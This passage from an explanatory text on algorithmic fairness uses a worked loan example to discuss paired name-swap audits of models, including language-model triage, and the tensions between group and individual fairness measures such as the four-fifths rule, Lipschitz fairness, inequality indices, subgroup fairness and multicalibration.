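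One reply is that a paired test doesn't need to change anyone's race. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that researchers can study the effect of perceived race, because they can change what a decision maker perceives. This argument applies especially well to a language model, which receives only text. If changing "White" to "Black" in that text repeatedly changes the model's triage rating, the hospital has a problem regardless of how race is defined.

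Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing only the group marker reduces race to its outward signs. This objection doesn't refute the test result, but it limits what an auditor can conclude from it. A name may also suggest class, age or nationality, so a flipped prediction shows a response to that name and not to race alone. Choosing which details to keep the same also requires judging which ones may fairly affect the decision. An auditor who keeps the address the same, for example, has in effect accepted it as a legitimate reason for treating people differently.

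### What both versions share

Changing only the group marker can hide an entire gap between groups. Suppose the lender refuses everyone in one district, where 400 of its group B applicants and 100 of its group A applicants live, and approves two-thirds of all other applicants. Its approval rates are 40% for group B and 60% for group A, as in the loan example. But if the auditor changes only the group marker, no decision flips, because both versions of each application have the same address.

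The pymetrics models never received names, so changing a name would not have affected them, although their logs showed gaps between racial groups. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) examines this problem in medicine. Young and Matthews cite it as evidence that details in clinical text can trigger bias even without explicit markers. An auditor could change the address or other proxies along with the name, but would have to decide which combinations are realistic and which differences are legitimate.

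Paired tests that swap names also can't reveal bias linked to how different groups write or what they ask about, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. If a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect, both versions of a request in that dialect will get the worse answer.

The share of flips in a test may also differ greatly from the share among real users. Suppose the marker changes 10% of borderline decisions and no others. If half the test cases are borderline, 5% of pairs will flip, but if only a tenth of real applicants are borderline, the marker will change the decision for 1% of applicants. Young and Matthews deliberately oversampled the most urgent cases, which made up 16.8% of their sample but 5.9% of the hospital's cases, so their flip rates don't show how many patients would get a different rating in practice. An operator can estimate that number by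 drawing test cases at random from its own log.

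## Where group and individual measures conflict

A lender that wants to narrow a gap between groups has to change its decisions about particular people. Some of those changes treat people with the same score differently.

### Narrowing the gap with 80 loans

Suppose that 80 of the 600 group B applicants the lender refused scored 0.5, just below the threshold of 0.6, and that the other 520 scored about 0.08. This puts more people just below the threshold than in the earlier table of scores, but the scores are still calibrated and the four cells of the loan table stay the same. Group A still has 100 applicants who scored 0.5.

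The lender now approves those 80 people as well, and 40 of them repay:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| Impact ratio | | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Repay, among those approved | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 30% | 13.3% | 20% |

The lender now narrowly passes the four-fifths rule, but it fails predictive parity and equal opportunity, both of which it passed before. If a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, the change reduces the lender's profit by 4%. It also leaves 40 more people with debts they can't pay.

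The 100 people in group A who scored 0.5 have the clearest complaint, because the lender refused them all even though they were as likely to repay as the 80 people it approved with the same score. If the distance between two applicants is the gap between their scores, the distance here is zero, yet the lender treated them as differently as possible. The lender could approve the 100 too, but that would raise group A's approval rate to 70% and lower the impact ratio back to 0.69.

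The original lender, by contrast, applies one threshold to everyone, so people with equal scores get equal decisions, but the groups' approval rates are 20 points apart. At a threshold of 0.2, the lender would approve 90% of group A and 48% of group B, a gap of 42 points.

### When similar treatment leads to equal rates

Dwork and colleagues worked out how far apart two groups' approval rates can be when a rule satisfies their Lipschitz condition, which limits the difference between two people's chances of approval to the distance between them. Suppose an analyst pairs each person in group B with someone in group A. The chances within each pair can differ by no more than the pair's distance, so the groups' approval rates can differ by no more than the average distance across all the pairs. The strictest limit comes from the pairing with the smallest average distance, known as the Earthmover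 distance:

| P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) | ≤ Earthmover distance between A and B

In the loan example, the best pairing matches applicants by rank, starting with the highest scorer in each group. Nobody in group B scores higher than their partner, so the average distance is the difference between the groups' average scores, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. A lender that satisfies the condition can therefore have a gap of up to 20 points. It would reach that limit if it gave each applicant a chance of approval equal to their score. A lender with a sharp threshold can exceed the limit because it violates the condition.

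Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal approval rates only when the groups are alike under the chosen distance. The guarantee also depends on the scale of that distance. If the lender doubled every distance, the theorem would rule out only gaps above 40 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues show that a rule requiring similar people to be treated similarly can still let a lender drive away most of a minority when the groups are far apart. In their example, 100 out of 1,000 people belong to the minority. Of these, 90 have poor credit, as do 90 of the other 900 people, and a lender shows all 180 an advertisement for a loan on worse terms. A hostile lender could replace it with an insulting one and drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else. The rule permits this because people with similar credit still see the same advertisement, and people with poor credit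 count as very different from people with good credit. Demographic parity would prevent it, but a lender that had to satisfy both rules would end up showing almost everyone the same mix of advertisements, whatever their credit.

The paper's compromise requires equal rates between the groups and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes the similar-treatment requirement for pairs from different groups. In a simplified version, the lender could approve the top 60% of each group. In group B, it would approve the 480 people who scored at least 0.5 and choose another 120 at random from the 520 who scored 0.08. About 231 of these 600 borrowers would default, compared with 360 if the lender chose all 600 by lottery. The people in group A who scored 0.5 would still have their complaint.

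In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) proved that such complaints are unavoidable when a developer equalises predictions between groups with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The intuition, as Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, is that if the groups' predictions initially differ, the smallest correction that makes them match has to depend on group membership. Two people with the same original prediction then get different results. Rescaling the distance between them doesn't help, because that distance is zero.

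For two groups of equal size, the correction that minimizes the squared change in scores gives each person the average of the two groups' scores at that person's rank within their own group. In the loan example, a score of 0.5 would become 0.60 in group B but 0.29 in group A. The theorem doesn't cover less accurate corrections, such as giving everyone the same score.

### Binns's argument that the conflict is only apparent

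Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that these disputes come from different beliefs about why groups differ. Someone who thinks the differences reflect people's own choices can accept the gap. Someone who blames unjust circumstances will want to correct for them. Binns argues that either person can find a suitable measure of both kinds:

| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
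|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Distance based on the raw records | Calibration within groups |
| Unjust circumstances | Distance adjusted for group membership | Demographic parity |

In one of his examples, a bank finds that women have repaid less often than men, partly because its clerks gave men more leeway on deadlines and partly because women were more often single parents with unpredictable costs. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it could use a group measure and equalise approval rates, or use an individual measure that gives a woman's late payments less weight when comparing her with a man. Either way, some men would lose loans to women with worse records on paper, so the bank would face that objection even if it chose the individual measure.

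Binns also doubts that individual measures treat people as individuals. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it still generalises from past cases, only about smaller groups. Judging a person on their own circumstances might require someone to consider facts that the model doesn't have.

His argument applies well to the 80 extra loans. If injustice lowered these applicants' scores by at least 0.1, they are comparable to people in group A who scored 0.6 or more, so the refused applicants in group A, who scored 0.5, have no complaint. If the groups differ because of their own choices, the complaint is valid, but the lender also had no reason to narrow the gap. The argument applies equally well to the single threshold, which is unfair under the first explanation and fair under the second.

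However, the two measures in each row of the table don't always agree. On the "own choices" view, the raw distance shows that the 80 loans were unfair to group A, but calibration doesn't, because the lender changed its decisions and not its scores. In the other row, a lender that chose group B's borrowers by lottery would satisfy demographic parity while ignoring every relevant difference within the group. Binns is probably right that the principles are compatible, but an auditor still needs both kinds of measure.

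Most real cases also lie between the two views, which Binns describes as the ends of a spectrum. If injustice explained half of the difference in repayment between groups A and B, a lender might aim for a gap of 10 points, but lenders rarely know how much of the difference injustice explains.

Correcting for injustice also does not change who repays, so 40 of the 80 new borrowers will default even if injustice is the only reason people in group B repay less often. Binns suggests it may be more productive to ask how to change the unjust structures themselves. In his example, the bank could start by giving women the same leeway on deadlines as men.

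### Splitting inequality into two parts

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure both kinds of unfairness with one index, which economists developed to study unequal incomes. Each person's benefit is the prediction minus the outcome, plus one. In the loan example, someone who gets a loan and defaults has a benefit of 2, someone who would have repaid but gets no loan has 0, and everyone else has 1. With n people and an average benefit of μ, the index is:

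I = (1/2n) Σ [ (bᵢ/μ)² − 1 ]

Here bᵢ is person i's benefit. The index is zero if everybody benefits equally. It is the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within groups. To find the between-group part, the analyst replaces each person's benefit with their group's average and recalculates the index.

The original lender gives 200 people a benefit of 2, another 200 a benefit of 0 and the remaining 1,600 a benefit of 1. The average is 1, so the index is (800 + 1,600 − 2,000) / 4,000 = 0.10. None of this is between groups, because undeserved approvals and wrongful refusals balance in each group, much as flips in opposite directions can cancel out in a paired test. After the 80 extra loans, the average benefit is still 1 in group A but 1.08 in group B:

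| | Original lender | After 80 more loans | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Defaults | 200 | 240 | 1,000 |
| Total inequality | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Between groups | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| Between groups, if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0 |

The 80 loans improve the impact ratio but increase the inequality between groups. This is because this definition of benefit treats the recorded outcome as what each person deserves, so an approval that ends in default counts as an undeserved advantage. Speicher and colleagues also list a definition that suits demographic parity, in which every approval counts as 1 and every refusal as 0. With that definition, the same loans reduce the inequality between groups from 0.020 to 0.006. An analyst who chooses between the two definitions therefore makes the same kind of judgement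 that Binns describes.

Total inequality falls after the 80 loans even though the lender still makes 400 wrong decisions. The loans replace 40 wrongful refusals with 40 defaults, which raises the average benefit, and differences between people add less to total inequality when the average is higher. Approving everyone reduces total inequality much further, although half the borrowers default. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the fairest rule by their index can be very inaccurate. In their tests on income and COMPAS data, the index kept rising as the models rejected more people.

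If two models approve the same number of people, the one with fewer errors always has the lower total, so the total adds no information about their fairness beyond the number of errors. The total also doesn't depend on which people are similar, so it doesn't reflect that the lender refused people in group A who had the same scores as the 80.

The split is still useful for finding side effects. Speicher and colleagues applied an existing method to the COMPAS data to equalise how often models labelled white and non-white defendants who didn't reoffend as risky. As the gap between the groups narrowed, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. At some settings, total inequality also rose.

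Most of the inequality in the tests was within groups. For one COMPAS model, total inequality reached about 0.6 at some thresholds, while inequality between groups never exceeded about 0.01. But a gap between groups can still be harmful when it accounts for a small share of the total. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, inequality between groups makes up only 4% of the original lender's total, yet the lender fails the four-fifths rule.

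### Gaps that appear only in combinations

A model can satisfy demographic parity by race and by sex and still refuse every Black woman. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The model approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else. Half of each race and half of each sex get approved, so checking race and sex separately reveals no gap. The face searches on the Police National Database had a less extreme version of this problem, since nearly all the false matches for Black people came from searches for women.

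Checking every combination of characteristics quickly produces very small groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin. That makes 840 combinations, so a lender with 2,000 applicants would average about two people in each.

Kearns and colleagues deal with this by giving less weight to small groups. For every group on a long list, they require that:

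(group's share of the population) × | overall approval rate − group's approval rate | ≤ γ

The tolerance, γ, is the same for every group. In the race and sex example, each combination makes up a quarter of the population and differs from the overall rate by 50 percentage points, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Because of the weighting, an auditor can check many groups with relatively little extra data. Under a standard statistical bound, the auditor needs about 18,400 applicants to estimate, to within one percentage point, the share of all applicants who both belong to one group and get a loan. Estimating that share for each of 1,024 groups at once takes about 53,100 applicants.

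The weighting also leaves small groups with little protection. If the overall approval rate is 50%, a lender could refuse everyone in a group that makes up 1% of its applicants and score only 0.005, which would pass with a tolerance of 0.01. An auditor who cares about such a group has to check it separately, with enough cases to measure the group's approval rate.

Searching through the groups is often harder than collecting the data. Kearns and colleagues showed that the search amounts to a prediction problem, in which the auditor trains a second model to predict the lender's decisions from protected characteristics alone. If this model does better than always guessing the more common decision, the people for whom it predicts the less common one form a group that the lender treats differently. In the example above, race or sex alone predicts half of the decisions correctly, but the two together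 predict all of them.

Under assumptions that were standard when Kearns and colleagues published their paper, no method can find the worst-treated group in every dataset in a practical amount of time. Ordinary machine learning often works anyway, but an auditor who finds no badly treated group can't conclude that none exists. On a dataset about communities and crime, Kearns and colleagues trained models to have roughly equal false positive rates across a very large number of groups defined by 18 protected characteristics. In their method, one program repeatedly searches for the worst-treated group, and another adjusts the model to treat that group better.

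Race-and-sex gaps like these seem to be common after developers try to make models fairer. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which standard methods often equalised results for each characteristic separately but left large gaps between groups defined by combinations of them.

### Multicalibration

Calibration within groups can also hide differences among smaller sets of people. Suppose 50 of the 520 people in group B who scored 0.08 had paid their rent on time for years, and 35 of those 50 would repay a loan, but only 5 of the other 470 would. A score of 0.08 is right on average but far too low for the reliable renters.

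Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a stricter requirement called multicalibration. Scores must be approximately calibrated in every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. The list could include every group defined by a combination of four recorded facts. An algorithm looks for people in a listed group who share a score, but whose average outcome differs from it by more than a set tolerance. It moves their scores towards the true average, then searches again. Each correction makes the scores more accurate, so the process eventually ends.

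In this example, the 50 renters' scores would rise to 0.7 and the lender would approve them. If group A's approvals stayed the same, the impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.75. The lender would also earn slightly more, without having to treat applicants with equal scores differently. Some of the conflict between group and individual fairness may therefore come from scores that are too coarse. But this depends on whether such applicants exist and whether the lender can find them. It normally refuses everyone who scores 0.08, so it would first have to learn how some of them repay.

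The guarantee requires a lot of data. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the number of cases grows in proportion to:

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Here α is the tolerance for calibration error, and γ now means the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the bound, but halving α multiplies it by 45. For α = 0.1 and groups that each make up at least a tenth of the population, the bound is 10 million times the logarithm of the number of groups, multiplied by an unspecified constant. This is a worst-case bound, so the method may work with much less data, but a lender with 2,000 applicants couldn't rely on the guarantee.

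Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration causes almost no loss of accuracy. Their theorem allows the mean squared error to be up to 6α higher than that of the best model it is compared with, where α is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, the allowed increase is 0.06, which is large next to the error of 0.145 for the lender's five-value score. The actual increase may be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees a negligible one only when the tolerance is very small, and smaller tolerances require more data.

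The paper presents multicalibration as a compromise between group and individual fairness. As the list of groups includes more and smaller ones, the scores have to come closer to each person's own chance of repaying. Unlike demographic parity, multicalibration doesn't require equal results for groups whose true chances differ. For example, Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and a genetic testing company shouldn't lower its Ashkenazi customers' predicted risk to make the groups match. It also shouldn't give all of them the same prediction, because other information may distinguish between them.

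Multicalibration does not correct for injustice in the data, as Hébert-Johnson et al. (2018) acknowledge. If past discrimination has left people in group B with lower pay, and so less able to repay, a multicalibrated score will accurately reflect their lower ability to repay.

### What experiments have measured

Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed 16 works that deal explicitly with both group and individual fairness. Most of the methods add two penalties to a model's training, one for gaps between groups and one for treating similar people differently. Developers can then vary the weight of each penalty and see how the results change. Enforcing one kind of fairness more strictly often worsens the other, although both sometimes improve together. The reviewers found little guidance on how to choose the weights.

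The evidence comes from a few datasets. According to the review's table, nine of the 16 works used the Adult income data, nine used German credit records and eight used COMPAS, with many using more than one. The trade-offs may be quite different in other kinds of data or in a live system. Most of the methods assume that developers know everyone's group. Only 56% of the works have public code that others could use to check the results.

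The computing demands of these methods are also poorly documented. Only one of the works systematically compared fairness, accuracy and computing time. Its method took between 0.03 and 453 seconds depending on the test, while Xu and Strohmer's took less than two minutes on one dataset and more than an hour on another.

Wu, Blume and Yeung suggest a simpler compromise for criminal justice, which is to minimise the harm from errors while keeping the gap in false negative rates within a small tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. In the loan example, the 80 extra loans leave false negative rates of 20% in group A and 10% in group B, a gap larger than that tolerance. To stay within it, the lender could make only 40 of the loans, which would raise the impact ratio to 0.73. It would then have to choose 40 people from 80 who all have the same score.
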